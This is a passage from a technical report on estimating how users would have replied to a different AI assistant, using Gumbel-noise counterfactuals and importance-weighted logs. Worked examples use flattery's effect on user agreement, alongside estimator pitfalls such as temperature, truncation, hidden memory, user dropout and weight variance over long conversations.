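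*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that conditioning on the recorded token always raises its counterfactual probability. In the three-word example, the probability of "Right" after a neutral turn rises from 0.4 to 0.57. This can be misleading when the same words mean something else in the new conversation. If Nadia began her recorded reply with "You're right", the method also makes those words more likely after the question about her sister, where the full reply might be "You're right, I never told her I was hurt".

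### Experiments with patients, stories, dialogue and essays

Oberst and Sontag tested their method on simulated patients with sepsis. They generated 1,000 patient histories using a good treatment policy, then learned a new policy from the data with blood glucose and diabetes status hidden. The new policy appeared better than the old one both when they reweighted the histories and when they simulated from a fitted model, although it was worse. Averaging the counterfactuals overestimated the new policy just as much, as the theorem suggests.

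The individual counterfactuals revealed the mistake. In about 10% of the histories, the patient died but the model predicted that the new policy would have saved them. The researchers looked at one of these and found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A developer could similarly have people read the conversations in which a user model predicts the largest change. The predictions don't have to be right for this, since their purpose is to show what the model has learned.

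If a language model wrote the original text, researchers can save the noise instead of inferring it. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) store the state of the random number generator and reuse it after changing a word. They had two models answer 2,000 questions, replaced one random token in each answer, and regenerated the rest. The new text was closer to the original when they reused the old noise than when they drew fresh noise. But small changes could still have large effects. When they renamed the heroine of a story from Lyra to Maeve, the opening stayed the same, but the sad ending became a happy one.

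Chatzi and colleagues also tried a standard sampler without the stability property. According to Ravfogel and colleagues, its counterfactuals were less similar to the original text. Both samplers draw tokens with the same probabilities, so the difference comes entirely from how they couple the original and counterfactual draws.

Their method is useful for comparing two assistants with a simulated user, though it can't be applied to Nadia's real reply. Suppose a developer simulates the reply to a flattering and a neutral turn and takes the difference in agreement. With separate noise, the variance of this difference is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.45. With shared noise and the most overlap, the difference is 1 for 30% of simulated users and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The developer then needs fewer than half as many simulated pairs for the same precision. The coupling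 doesn't have to be true of real users for this purpose, because the average difference is 0.3 either way.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Training for Neural Dialogue Generation*, were early to use the three steps in dialogue. They wanted to train a chatbot on good alternatives to recorded responses from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. They didn't have the policy of the person who wrote each response, so they fitted a model to the responses and used it to infer the noise. They then fed that noise to the chatbot, and a second network rewarded its responses when they seemed human.

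Responses built on inferred noise earned higher rewards on average than responses built on fresh noise. On 200 test dialogues, human judges preferred the chatbot trained this way in 32% of judgements and the same chatbot without the method in 24%, with the rest tied. For a second type of chatbot, the figures were 46% and 33%. These results show that inferred noise helps training, but Zhu and colleagues couldn't check whether a particular counterfactual was what the person would have written. They also changed who wrote the response and kept the earlier turns the same, so the method as they used it doesn't predict a user's reply to a different assistant.

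*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to human writing. Its system rewrites a student's text to earn a different score on one criterion while still resembling the original. The system infers noise from the student's text and reuses that noise with a prompt that specifies the new score. A setting, β, multiplies the noise, and higher values keep the result closer to the original.

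On summaries by school students, reusing the noise raised similarity to the original from 0.31 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, without training the language model. Fine-tuning the model on student writing raised similarity to 0.80, but the rewrites no longer matched the requested scores. Agreement with those scores was −0.03, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Further training on pairs of better and worse matches raised agreement to 0.67 but lowered similarity to 0.39. The noise carries a lot of information about the original text, but reusing it can preserve features that were supposed to change. In a conversation, the user's reply might stay too close to the recorded one even when the assistant's new turn calls for a different answer.

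The method also differs from hindsight Gumbel sampling in how it draws the recorded token's noise. To avoid calculating a normalising constant, it uses a Gumbel distribution cut off at a minimum, which guarantees that the token is selected but gives the noise the wrong distribution. In the running example with β = 1, this would put agreement after a neutral turn at 0.47 on average instead of 0.40. The researchers used β = 0.1 or 0.05, which changes the probabilities further. Neither choice matters for producing example essays, but a developer who needs correct frequencies should use the original algorithm.

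### The noise describes the model's errors as well as the user

In all these methods, the inferred noise belongs to the language model that stands in for the person. If Nadia makes a typo to which the user model gives a very low probability, the algorithm infers noise that strongly favours that typo at that position. With a user model that gives typos a higher probability, it would infer different noise from the same reply. McNichols and colleagues therefore describe their results as counterfactuals under a proxy model, not under the students' real writing process. They think that noise from a model without fine-tuning mostly reflects how badly the model fits student writing, and that fine-tuning made the noise more meaningful.

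The Gumbel model draws the noise independently for every token, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as capturing unobserved properties such as a user's profile. The noise inferred from Nadia's second message is therefore unrelated to the noise in her third, even though a trait such as patience would affect both. Any lasting trait has to come from the conversation history that the user model reads. Each noise value is also tied to a position in the reply, so one extra word at the start of the new reply shifts the later words onto different values, and noise inferred from a noun may be used to sample a verb.

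The estimate depends heavily on which features of the user are assumed to stay the same. In the earlier example, half the users are easygoing and agree with 0.8 of flattering turns and 0.5 of neutral ones, while the sceptical half agree with 0.6 and 0.3. Nadia's agreement after flattery raises the probability that she is easygoing from 0.5 to 0.57. If only this trait carries over to the other version, and everything else about her reply is momentary chance, she would have agreed with a neutral turn with probability 0.57 × 0.5 + 0.43 × 0.3 = 0.41. The Gumbel model also keeps the momentary chance fixed and gives a probability of 0.57. Several conversations with the same people could show how strong such lasting traits are, but not how someone would have replied to a different turn at the same moment.

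### When a training objective needs the coupling

The path-specific objective described earlier combines what happens under the trained assistant with the reply the user would have given to the reference assistant. Let Y_a be whatever the reward takes from the user's actual response to the trained assistant's turn a, and let U_ā be the imputed reply to the reference assistant's turn ā. If the reward is a sum of two parts,

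R = r_1(a, Y_a) + r_2(a, U_ā)

then its average is the sum of the two averages, and a developer can estimate each part without knowing how they go together in one person. The same is true, as noted earlier, if the reward uses only the assistant's words and the imputed replies. In both cases, a draw from the average or branched reply distribution is enough.

The coupling matters when the reward depends on the combination of a user's responses in the two versions, rather than on each separately. Suppose half of all users phone their sister after the trained assistant's turn, and 43% would have agreed with the reference assistant. If the reward is half a point for each, its average is 0.465 under any coupling. If the reward is one point only when both are true of the same user, its average can be anything from 0 to 0.43, and it is 0.215 if the two responses are independent.

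A developer might run into this when trying to penalise influence. One possible penalty is how much flattery raises the agreement rate, which is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and can be calculated without a coupling. Another is the share of users who agreed with the flattering turn but would not have agreed with a neutral one. From the table, that share is between 0.30 and 0.60. The Gumbel model gives 0.30, which makes flattery look as harmless as the data allow. The upper limit of 0.60 is a safer choice for this penalty, and it can be calculated from the two agreement rates alone.

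## Reweighting logged conversations

Reweighting uses only replies that real people wrote, so it avoids the user model that rewriting requires and any errors that model would add to the estimate. But the developer has to know how probable each recorded assistant turn was under both the original assistant and the new one.

### Deriving the weight

The probability of a conversation up to the user's reply u_{t+1} is, as before, a product of user factors P and assistant factors π. Let P_ref be this probability with the reference assistant and P_log the same probability with the logging assistant. In the ratio P_ref / P_log the user factors cancel, and what remains is the importance weight:

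w_t = Π_{k=1..t} π_ref(a_k | h_{k−1}, u_k) / π_log(a_k | h_{k−1}, u_k)

Let f be anything measured on the conversation so far, for example 1 if the reply agrees with the assistant and 0 if it doesn't. Its average under the reference assistant is

E_ref[f] = Σ P_ref · f = Σ P_log · w_t · f = E_log[w_t · f]

where the sums run over all possible conversations. The right-hand side is an average over conversations with the logging assistant, so the developer can estimate it from the log. However complicated the users' behaviour is, she never has to describe it.

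In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) split the probability of a conversation in the same way and call the reweighting formula a classic result. They train their assistant on a different objective because the ratios can be very large, and this problem gets worse with every turn.

The product stops at a_t because nothing the assistant writes later can affect a reply the user has already sent. Including the ratios for later turns would add noise but not bias, since each ratio averages exactly 1 whatever came before. In the running example, that average is 0.8 × 0.125 + 0.2 × 4.5 = 1. In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for training, that the correct weight for a single token is the product of the ratios up to and including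 that token. They also show that two popular shortcuts are biased. One uses only the current token's ratio, and the other uses the geometric mean of all the ratios in a response.

Each reply in a conversation therefore has its own weight. To estimate how many times a user would agree over a whole conversation, the developer adds up the weights of the replies in which the user agreed. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls this per-decision importance sampling.

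In a conversation, the last turn's ratio alone estimates the branched reply, which is useful but is not the average reply. In the after-effect version of the running example, the second turn's ratio alone gives an agreement rate of 0.57 at the second reply, while the full product gives 0.45, the correct average. A developer can estimate either quantity from the same log, but she has to use the full product for the average and the last ratio alone for the branched reply.

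### The running example with weights

In the one-turn example, the logging assistant flatters with probability 0.8 and the reference assistant with probability 0.1. A reply to a flattering turn gets a weight of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, and a reply to a neutral turn gets 0.9/0.2 = 4.5.

| Assistant turn | Logged replies | Agree | Weight | Weighted replies | Weighted agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 800 | 560 | 0.125 | 100 | 70 |
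| Neutral | 200 | 80 | 4.5 | 900 | 360 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | | 1,000 | 430 |

The weighted agreement rate is 430/1,000 = 0.43, which is correct. The calculation uses only the replies and the assistants' probabilities, not the agreement rates of 0.7 and 0.4.

The weights add up to 1,000 here because exactly 200 of the logged turns were neutral. In a real log, the number of neutral turns would be a little higher or lower by chance. Suppose 220 turns were neutral and 780 flattering, with users agreeing at the same rates as before. The weighted agreements then add up to 546 × 0.125 + 88 × 4.5 = 464, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated agreement rate of 0.46. The same calculation for replies that don't agree gives 0.62, so the two shares add up to more than 1. In a small sample, the estimated agreement rate can exceed 1 by itself. If three of ten turns are neutral and all three users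 agree, it is at least 1.35.

The self-normalised estimator avoids this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of replies:

Σ_i w_i f_i / Σ_i w_i

With 220 neutral turns, the weights add up to 1,087.5, and the estimate is 464/1,087.5 = 0.427. Estimated rates now always fall between 0 and 1, and the shares of different replies always add up to 1. However, the estimator now has a small bias, which disappears as the log grows. The bias is easiest to see with a log of one conversation, where the estimator returns what happened in that conversation, whatever its weight.

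### From a rate to a whole distribution

The same weights work for any property of a reply, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance what to measure. She assigns each logged reply the share w_i / Σ_j w_j, and the replies with their shares estimate the whole distribution of u_{t+1} under the reference assistant.

For example, take the earlier vocabulary of "Right", "Maybe" and "No", with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 after flattery and 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 after a neutral turn. Their shares are 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12 in the log, and 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19 after weighting. With real replies, she could calculate the median length or the share that contain a question in the same way. She could also draw replies at random in proportion to their weights and read them to get an impression of how users would talk to the reference assistant. These replies have typos and abrupt endings that simulated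 ones lack.

The weights can also be used when fitting a model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies them to human judgements of pairs of answers from an early version of an assistant, which training then changed. Each pair is weighted by its probability under the new version divided by its probability under the old one, so the reward model can be refitted for the new version without collecting more judgements.

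Reweighting can't show what Nadia would have written after a neutral turn. Her history occurs only once in the log, and a weight can only change how much the reply she gave counts. A developer still needs a user model to estimate how a conversation with a particular recorded opening would have continued.

### Where the assistants' probabilities come from

In the examples, an assistant turn is one of two labels. The log-probability of a real assistant turn, like that of a user turn, is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, including that of the token that ends the turn. Small differences per token therefore add up to large differences per turn. If a turn has 100 tokens and the reference assistant's log-probability averages 0.05 lower per token, the ratio for the turn is e^−5, or about 0.007.

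Part of this spread comes from details that don't affect how users react. In *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xie, He and colleagues (2026) discuss a recommender that picks items one after another, although the outcome depends only on which items end up on the page. Weighting by the order of the picks adds needless variance, so they merge all the orders that lead to the same page. When an assistant reasons in hidden text before replying, that reasoning is a similar detail. A developer who has recorded both the reasoning and the reply can include both in the ratio, and her estimate will be right on average but noisier than necessary. If she has recorded only the reply, its exact probability is a sum over all the reasoning that could have come before it, which nobody can calculate directly.

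She could go further and merge all flattering turns into one category, as the running example does. She would then draw many turns from each assistant at the same point in the conversation and count how many flatter. Merging them is valid only if users react to the category and not to the particular words, which is the consistency problem from the beginning of the report.

#### Temperature and truncation

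The probabilities have to be the ones the assistant actually used to draw its turn. Most systems adjust the model's raw probabilities first. A temperature T changes the probability p(v) of each token v to

p_T(v) = p(v)^{1/T} / Σ_{v′} p(v′)^{1/T}

so that a value below 1 makes likely tokens even likelier. Suppose the model's raw probabilities are 0.8 for a flattering turn and 0.2 for a neutral one, but the company runs it at a temperature of 0.5. For simplicity, apply the formula to the two kinds of turn as if they were tokens. The assistant then flatters with probability 0.64/0.68 = 0.94. If the log has the raw probabilities, a developer will use weights of 0.125 and 4.5, and the self-normalised estimate comes out at 0.49 instead of 0.43. The average weight is then 0.38 when it should be about 1, a useful warning sign that self-normalisation would hide.

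This mistake is easy to make. According to its user guide, the widely used language model software vLLM by default returns log-probabilities from the model's raw output, before applying temperature or penalties for repeated words. A separate setting returns the adjusted values.

Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p, then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If the next token has three candidates with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and p is 0.85, the third is removed and the others rise to 0.78 and 0.22. The raw probabilities of the logged tokens are therefore lower than the probabilities they were sampled with, so using them makes the weights too high. If truncation removes a tenth of the probability at each of 20 tokens, the weight is too high by a factor of (1/0.9)^20, or about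 8.

The removed tokens have probability zero, so the log has no user responses to turns that contain them. *Stale but Stable* (2026), which is about training, gives two remedies. One is to switch truncation off when collecting the conversations, and the other is to save the list of permitted tokens at each step and apply it to the second model. The second remedy makes the ratios well defined, but here the estimate would then be for a different assistant, a version of the reference assistant limited to the logging assistant's permitted tokens. Truncation in the reference assistant doesn't cause this problem, because logged turns that it could never write get a weight of zero.

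Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it leaves no randomness. If the logging assistant is greedy, only one turn is possible after each history, and the log contains no alternatives to it. If only the reference assistant is greedy, a logged turn gets a nonzero weight only when it matches the reference assistant's turn word for word, which is very rare unless the turn is only a few words long.

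#### Different software, different probabilities

When the log has no probabilities but the logging model still exists, the developer can calculate them by running the model over the transcripts. The software used for this often differs from the software that generated the turns, and the two can compute different token probabilities for the same model. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares such pairs of programs. The differences are small for most tokens, but the largest in a batch can reach about 1.0 in log-probability, which changes a weight by a factor of about 2.7.

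In one greedy response from a model with 8 billion parameters, the serving program produced the word "that" where the other program ranked a colon followed by a line break highest. With greedy decoding, the other program would therefore assign zero probability to a turn the assistant wrote.

*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists further causes of mismatch. The company may have updated the model since. Converting tokens to text and back can produce different tokens, but saving the original token numbers avoids this. A system may also keep or drop responses depending on how they turned out, so the collection no longer represents what the assistant wrote. Li, Zhou and Lan are concerned with training, where such errors feed into the next version of the model. A one-off estimate has no such loop, but it multiplies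 over many more tokens than a single-token correction does. The safest course is to save the token numbers, the model version and the adjusted log-probabilities when the assistant writes each turn.

#### Estimated probabilities

Sometimes nobody can recover the exact probabilities, for example because the company has retired the model. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes logs from a mixture of policies, whose combined probability is generally not available as a formula.

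If the developer has the individual versions and knows how much traffic each one got, she can still calculate the weight, but she has to average the versions' probabilities for the whole conversation, not for each turn. Suppose two versions each handle a random half of the conversations and flatter in each turn with probabilities 0.95 and 0.65. The probability of two neutral turns is then (0.05² + 0.35²)/2 = 0.0625, and their weight is 12.96. Averaging turn by turn would give a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and a weight of 20.25. That weight is too high because an assistant that has written one neutral turn is probably the second version, which is more likely than the first to write another.

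Otherwise, she can fit a model of the logging assistant to the log. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for a health coach that seven students had used. They reduced each assistant turn to two choices: which tool the coach used, if any, and whether it answered briefly or in detail. They trained a classifier to predict each choice from the situation and multiplied the ratios for the two choices. They capped each weight at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of the weights.

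The predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.157 on average for the tools and 0.050 for the style. An error of 0.157 matters a lot when the true probability is low. If a neutral turn has a true probability of 0.2 but the classifier estimates 0.357, its weight falls from 4.5 to 2.5. Ozolcer and Bae also weight each turn on its own, given the conversation before it, and don't claim unbiased values for whole conversations, so in this report's terms they estimate effects from a recorded opening. Their figures come from 280 rated turns from seven people, and are better evidence that the method can run on real logs than that its answers are accurate.

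Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the logging policy from the same data often gave a smaller error than using the true probabilities. In the log with 220 neutral turns, replacing 0.8 and 0.2 with the observed frequencies of 0.78 and 0.22 gives weights of 0.128 and 4.09. The estimate is then exactly 0.43, because the new weights correct for the 20 extra neutral turns.

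But counting works only when the same few choices recur. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that when an error repeats at every turn, the resulting bias can grow exponentially with the number of turns. For example, if a fitted model puts the probability of a neutral turn at 0.18 instead of 0.20, the weight after ten neutral turns is nearly three times too high.

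### Information that the transcript leaves out

Sequential ignorability holds by construction if the assistant reads only the recorded text and draws its turns at random. It can fail if the assistant also uses a memory or hidden instructions missing from the log, or documents that a search system retrieves for a particular person. The right weights can sometimes correct the resulting bias.

Suppose half the users are receptive to flattery, and the logging assistant recognises them from a memory that the log omits. It flatters receptive users with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.7. Receptive users agree with 0.9 of flattering turns and 0.6 of neutral ones, while the others agree with 0.5 and 0.2. Overall, as before, the assistant flatters with probability 0.8, and users agree with 0.64 of its turns.

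A developer who doesn't know about the memory uses the weights 0.125 and 4.5. The log has 580 agreements after flattering turns and 60 after neutral ones, so her estimate is (580 × 0.125 + 60 × 4.5)/1,000 = 0.3425. It is too low because only 50 of the 200 neutral turns went to receptive users, who are half of all users. Weights that take the memory into account restore the balance:

| Users and assistant turn | Logged replies | Agree | Weight | Weighted replies | Weighted agreements |
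|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptive, flattering | 450 | 405 | 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 | 50 | 45 |
| Receptive, neutral | 50 | 30 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | 450 | 270 |
| Others, flattering | 350 | 175 | 0.1/0.7 = 0.143 | 50 | 25 |
| Others, neutral | 150 | 30 | 0.9/0.3 = 3 | 450 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | | 1,000 | 430 |

The estimate is now 0.43, which is correct.

The developer can calculate the last two columns without knowing who is receptive. She needs only the probability with which the assistant chose each turn, and software that saves this probability when the assistant writes the turn will record 0.9 or 0.7, not 0.8. Saved probabilities therefore give the right answer even if the company has since deleted the memory, provided the reference assistant doesn't use it. If she recalculated or estimated the probabilities from the transcript alone, she would get 0.3425 again. This is a stronger reason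 than software differences for saving the probabilities when the assistant writes its turns.

If the reference assistant also uses the memory or searches for documents itself, the developer needs that material too, because she can't calculate the numerator of the ratio without it.

Saved probabilities don't help when users choose which assistant they talk to. Suppose the product has a friendly mode that always flatters and a plain mode that never does, and that every receptive user picks the friendly mode while everyone else picks the plain one. Each turn then has a saved probability of 1 in its mode. The self-normalised estimate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, far below the true value of 0.43. No weighting can correct this, because the log contains no replies from receptive users to neutral turns. Assigning the mode at random, even for a small share of users, would provide some of those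 replies.

Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, faced both kinds of problem with human counsellors, for whom there are no probabilities to log. They studied Crisis Text Line, a text-message service for people in distress, and asked whether it should give more conversations to counsellors with certain habits, such as positive language. Counsellors choose their shifts, and the people who write at night differ from those who write in the afternoon. Counsellors also react to the person they are talking to, so one who often says "you're welcome" may simply have grateful clients.

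The platform assigns conversations at random within a shift, so the researchers compared counsellors only within the same shift. To deal with the second problem, they measured each counsellor's habits in one half of the conversations and the outcomes in the other half. The link between positive language and good ratings largely disappeared, which suggests that it mostly reflected clients who were easier to help. The results still suggested that writing longer messages and echoing the client's words might improve ratings.

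If a language model reads only the transcript, the full text already accounts for how it reacts to the user, so there is no need to split the conversations. The shift problem remains when users choose their assistant or a company assigns them one based on information missing from the log. The natural remedy, for assistants too, is then to compare conversations within groups that the company assigned at random.

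### Users who leave

Leaving counts as one of the possible values of u_{t+1}, as it does in a user model. Its probability P(leave | h_t) cancels from the weight like that of any other reply, and a conversation that the user leaves stays in the analysis, weighted by the assistant turns it contains.

Developers may prefer to analyse only long conversations, since these have more to measure. This misleads because users decide which conversations become long. Suppose that after the first reply and the assistant's answer, users who agreed write again with probability 0.9 and users who didn't agree write again with probability 0.3, whatever the assistant answered. In the running example:

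| | Logging assistant | Reference assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at the first reply, all conversations | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Agreement at the first reply, only conversations that continue | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Users who leave after the first reply | 0.32 | 0.44 |

A developer who discards the short conversations and then applies the correct weights will estimate an agreement rate of 0.69 instead of 0.43. The weights use only the assistants' probabilities, so they can't correct for a selection that users made. She also misses that more users would leave with the reference assistant (bottom row), which may be the most important result for her company. She can estimate this from the full log by weighting departures like any other reply.

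For later replies, the agreement rate among remaining users is valid but hard to interpret, because an assistant that drove away everyone who disagreed with it would reach 100%. It is better to report three shares of all users: those who agree, those who don't, and those who have already left.

At Crisis Text Line, counsellor and client brought 72% of conversations to a proper close, and in the rest the client stopped answering. The closed conversations averaged 28.4 messages and the abandoned ones 20.0. Zhang and colleagues note that this difference may be close to a tautology, since an abandoned conversation ends early by definition. A counsellor's average conversation length seemed to predict how often their conversations closed properly, but the relationship shrank drastically when the researchers measured length and closure in separate conversations, and it was no longer significant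 once they also compared within shifts.

People leave conversations for many reasons. Gao, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems*, mention users losing patience after too many turns, while a client of the crisis service may have a low phone battery. Reweighting doesn't require knowing why someone left, as long as outside causes like the battery are equally common with either assistant.

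The log must distinguish a user who left from a conversation that the system cut off, for instance at a maximum length or at the end of the recording period. If the system stops every conversation after 20 turns, the log can't show whether users would have continued. Missing ratings also need care, because users choose whether to give them. In the health coach study, users had rated 80% of the turns, and Ozolcer and Bae divided the weight of each rated turn by an estimate of the probability that the user would rate it. This works only if the recorded circumstances explain who gives a rating, and the assistant's saved probabilities don't support that assumption.

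## Why long conversations make the weights unusable

A logged conversation's weight is the product of one ratio per assistant turn. As conversations get longer, these products become so unequal that a few conversations can determine the whole estimate, however large the log is. Researchers call this the curse of horizon, where the horizon is the number of steps.

The effective sample size measures how unequal the weights are. For n conversations with weights w_1, …, w_n, it is

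(Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

which is n if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single conversation has all the weight. Because importance weights average 1, the effective sample size of a large log is about n divided by the mean squared weight.

In the running example, a flattering turn has a ratio of 0.125 and a neutral turn has a ratio of 4.5. The mean squared ratio is 0.8 × 0.125² + 0.2 × 4.5² = 4.0625, and each further turn multiplies the mean squared weight by this number:

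| Assistant turns | Mean squared weight | What a million conversations are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.06 | 246,154 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 60,592 |
| 5 | 1,107 | 904 |
| 10 | 1,224,430 | 0.8 |

After five turns, an agreement rate of 0.43 has a standard error of about 0.016. A million conversations with the reference assistant itself would reduce it to 0.0005.

The figure of 0.8 can't come from an actual log, because the formula never gives less than 1 for one. The reference assistant writes ten neutral turns in a row in 35% of its conversations, while the logging assistant does so in about one in ten million. A log of a million conversations therefore has only a 10% chance of containing even one such conversation, which would have a weight of 3.4 million. An estimate from a log without one leaves out about a third of the reference assistant's conversations. The effective sample size calculated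 from that log is about 11, which is higher than 0.8 only because the largest weight is missing, so the developer would probably not notice the problem.

### Whole turns of real text

For real text, the Kullback-Leibler divergence gives a limit on the effective sample size. The divergence of the reference assistant from the logging assistant is the average of log(π_ref/π_log) over turns that the reference assistant writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Multiplying a turn's probability under the logging assistant by its weight gives its probability under the reference assistant, so

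E_log[w²] = E_ref[w] = E_ref[e^{log w}] ≥ e^{E_ref[log w]} = e^D

where D is the divergence. The inequality holds because the average of an exponential is never smaller than the exponential of the average. The effective sample size is therefore at most about n · e^{−D}. In the running example, D is 1.15 and the limit on the mean squared weight is 3.1, so the true value of 4.06 is worse than the bound requires.

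Suppose the two assistants diverge by 0.05 nats per token and a turn has 200 tokens, so the divergence per turn is 10 nats. After one turn, a million conversations have an effective sample size of at most 1,000,000/e^10, or about 45. Divergences add up over turns, so an effective sample size of 45 after two turns would take at least 22 billion conversations.

The assumed 0.05 nats per token is not extreme. Li and colleagues, discussed in the last section, compared a small model in training with the slightly older version that had written the text. By the eleventh training step, the log-ratio averaged −0.15 per token over the older version's text, which measures the divergence in the opposite direction from the 0.05 figure. The effective sample size had dropped below half, even though each weight covered only a single token. It would still have been 74% if the log-ratios had followed a normal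 distribution, so a few tokens with extreme ratios caused much of the drop.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B answer 4,961 opening prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people talk to anonymous models, and weighted the whole answers to represent other assistants. The effective sample size was 0.7% of the answers for a larger Llama model and 0.6%, or about 30 answers, for Llama 3.3 70B with different instructions. If a second turn multiplied the effective sample size by 0.6% again, a million two-turn conversations would have an effective sample size of 36.

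Part of this loss comes from errors in the probabilities. For a copy of the logging model with the same instructions, every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was 26% of the actual one. If five turns each had this loss, a million conversations would have an effective sample size of about 1,200, even for estimating the assistant that produced them.

In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the target assistant writes N answers to a problem and submits the one that a scoring model rates highest. With 3,973 school mathematics problems, the effective sample size fell to about 25 at N = 256. If no two answers tie, the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 4.5 nats at N = 256. This limits the effective sample size to at most 42, which is not far above the measured value.

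*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 2.1 out of 500 patients for decisions over several steps. The log came from clinicians, and the target policy was a language model choosing treatments. One patient had 63% of the total weight, even though the researchers had limited the ratio at each step. The limit affected 89% of the ratios.

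Most logged conversations get almost no weight. In the running example, a typical ten-turn conversation, with eight flattering turns and two neutral ones, has a weight of about 0.0000012. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2020) proves that under fairly general conditions the weight of almost every logged sequence shrinks exponentially with its length. The average weight stays at 1 only because a few rare sequences have enormous weights.

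### Using fewer ratios

The per-decision weights from the previous section leave out the ratios for turns after the reply being measured. The first reply therefore keeps its effective sample size of 246,154 conversations however long the conversations become, but the weight for the tenth reply still includes all ten ratios.

Per-decision weights never increase the variance of the estimate for a single reply, but Liu and colleagues show that they can increase the variance of a total over several replies. In one of their two-step examples, switching from a single weight for the whole sequence to per-decision weights raises the variance from 0.12 to 0.245. In another, the same switch lowers it from 0.54 to 0.45.

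The increase can happen because errors that would have cancelled no longer do. Suppose a developer wants to know how much agreement changes between the first and second replies, and every user repeats her first answer. With one weight per conversation, each conversation contributes zero, so the estimate is exactly right. With per-decision weights, the two replies of a user who agreed get different weights and don't cancel. For a thousand conversations with the running example's ratios, the estimated change has a standard error of 0.07.

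Even with per-decision weights, the variance usually grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Liu and colleagues prove that it grows only polynomially if later outcomes count for little enough. Under one of their conditions, each reply in the running example could count for at most 1/4.5, or 22%, as much as the one before, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on the first two replies.

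She can also drop the ratios for early turns that no longer affect the user. In the basic running example, agreement depends only on the last assistant turn, so she needs only the last ratio, and a million conversations of any length leave 246,154 effective conversations. If flattery has an after-effect on the next reply, she needs the last two ratios, which leave 60,592. Using only the last ratio in that case would give the rate for the branched reply instead.

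Dropping ratios therefore biases the estimate by whatever effect the dropped turns had. With real users, such an effect is hard to rule out. Even if Nadia has forgotten the compliment in the first turn by her tenth message, it may be why she is still talking to the assistant.

### Capping and smoothing the weights

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit itself. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a paper on training language models, notes that practical systems often do this and that it introduces bias. For the fifth reply in the running example, the self-normalised estimate from a million conversations changes as follows:

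| Largest weight allowed | Estimated agreement rate | Effective conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.43 | 904 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 9,700 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 28,500 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 75,900 |

As the limit falls, the estimate moves towards the logged rate of 0.64, because clipping reduces the influence of the conversations that most resemble the reference assistant's. Clipping can still be worthwhile in a small log. With 10,000 conversations, the unclipped estimate has a standard error of about 0.16. A limit of 100 reduces it to 0.05 but adds a bias of 0.04. The developer can't calculate that bias from the clipped estimate, and as the log grows, the bias soon matters more than the noise.

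Landesberg and Narayan replaced the raw weights with smoother ones that rise or fall steadily with the score a judge model gives each answer, a gentler approach than a fixed limit. For the assistant with different instructions, this raised the effective sample size from 0.6% to 95%. But when they used such weights to rank pairs of assistants, they got the order right only 47% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would. They blame this mainly on types of answer that are rare in the log.

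A high effective sample size also limits how far a weighted estimate can differ from the log's unweighted average. The difference is at most the standard deviation of the weights times that of the outcome. With an effective sample size of 95%, the weights have a standard deviation of about 0.22. In the running example, agreement in the log has a standard deviation of 0.48, so the weighted rate can't be lower than about 0.53. The correct rate is 0.43, which no set of weights with an effective sample size above 84% could produce.

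*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, 2026) weights each turn by the geometric mean of its token ratios. A 200-token turn whose token ratios multiply to e^−10 then gets a weight of e^−0.05, or about 0.95. This helped keep the training of search agents stable. In an estimate of users' replies, weights so close to 1 would mostly reproduce the logged average.

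### Weights on a summary of the conversation

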